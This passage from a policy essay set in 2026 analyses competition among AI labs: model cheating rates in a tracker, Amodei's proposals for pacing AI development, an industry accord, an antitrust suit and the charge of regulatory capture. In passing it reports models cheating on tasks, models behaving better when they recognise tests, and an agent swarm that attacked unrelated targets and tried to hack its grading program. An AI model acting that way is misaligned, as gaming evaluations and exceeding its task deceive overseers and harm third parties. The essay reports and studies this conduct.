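These results don't establish that companies cut corners when they fall behind, even though the two leaders did best and xAI did very badly. The main reason for doubt is the difference between Google's two models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from one company with the same competitors. That difference, about 55 percentage points, is larger than the one between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon. Google's place in the race therefore doesn't fully explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so much.

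The models differ in size, age, cost and training. Google's Flash models, for example, are its smaller and cheaper ones. A stronger model can also finish more tasks without cheating, so a low cheating score may reflect its ability more than its developer's care. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. To learn about the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar models that one developer built under more and less competitive pressure.

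The tracker shows that a close race doesn't inevitably produce badly behaved models. OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level in November, and their models were among the least likely to cheat.

### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI.

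Amodei took up the idea of slowing down in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

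He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said parts of the second were "legally challenging" without government support.

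The evaluators could tell competitors and the public whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing how it trains its models. This kind of openness would not shrink any company's lead, and by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, it would make restraint easier to maintain.

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by the evening of the day the essay came out. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Trump saw AI as a contest with a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hanson warned about this kind of talk in 2008.

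At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House. Basu describes it as deliberately light, with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It set no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start".

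In November Amodei outlined a law for the leading companies that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought was infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states get ahead.

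Supporting a slower pace is easier than agreeing on terms, though. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. A day earlier, Terry (2026) had described in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a cold reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's specific proposals.

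### The antitrust suit and the charge of capture

Competitors that agree to release better products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Patriot Post on the day of the lawsuit, carried a demand that the companies stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

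When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a sensible middle course. Companies can share test results and safety methods without agreeing on how fast to develop AI, and guidance would clarify what the law allows. An agreement on speed is harder to distinguish from a cartel, because it would make customers wait longer for better models. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition, so seeking a statutory limit on speed is legally safer for the companies than agreeing on one privately.

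David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules that would serve their own interests. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the leaders want to protect their market position and block newcomers. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is ahead.

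The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost money, which a company worth a trillion dollars can spare and a start-up may not have. A speed limit, however, holds back the leading companies and gives the others time to catch up. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

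In Gan's model, a common rule greatly reduces the danger whether or not the laboratories have selfish reasons for wanting it. But their motives matter for the details, such as who counts as a leading company and who chooses the evaluators, which is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to draft the law.

### Easy agreement, or no way to stop alone

The heads of rival laboratories quickly supported Amodei, which could mean that a close race makes restraint easier, because no laboratory had much of a lead to lose if they all slowed down together. Or they may have asked for outside rules because each was afraid to slow down while the others continued.

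Timing is a problem for the first explanation. The companies had been close for about two years before they made these requests. The danger, or at least their view of it, changed in the summer of 2026, since Amodei's two reasons were faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Musk's support doesn't fit well either. His company was about ten months behind in June, so it wasn't one of the near-equals, and a developer that far back can gain ground if the leaders have to wait.

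Anthropic's conduct somewhat supports the second explanation. It adopted the evaluators alone, which delays it little. In November it took further voluntary steps towards the framework, but Amodei presented them as only a beginning. In September he had argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that expected to lose nothing by slowing down alone would have less need to coordinate. Antitrust law complicates this inference, however, because companies willing to make a private agreement might still have to ask for a law.

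The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days gives a way to estimate what slowing down alone would cost. The company could keep working during the wait, but with its previous model as an assistant. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *d* days sets the company back by

*d* × (1 − 1/*k*)

The table takes a wait of 75 days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Time lost by waiting 75 days |
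|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.5 days |
| 2 times | 37.5 days |
| 5 times | 60 days |

If every company had to wait, they would all lose about the same time and keep their places, though foreign developers outside the rule could gain on them. Whether a company that waits alone keeps its place depends on how far behind the next one is. In June Anthropic needed seven weeks to match OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI could have waited alone and stayed ahead even if its new model had doubled the speed of research. In November OpenAI matched Anthropic in about a week, so Anthropic would have lost first place with even the smallest loss of time in the table.

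But it would have lost first place by only a few days. Hanson and the Armstrong model differ on whether that should frighten a company, and the June interruption suggests that a company can survive a gap of a few weeks. A company that waited voluntarily would therefore lose fairly little as long as each new model speeds up research only modestly. It would lose much more once new models multiply the speed of research, which is the situation Amodei wants the law to prevent. If the companies are willing to slow down without a law, they have more reason to do it early than to wait for Congress.
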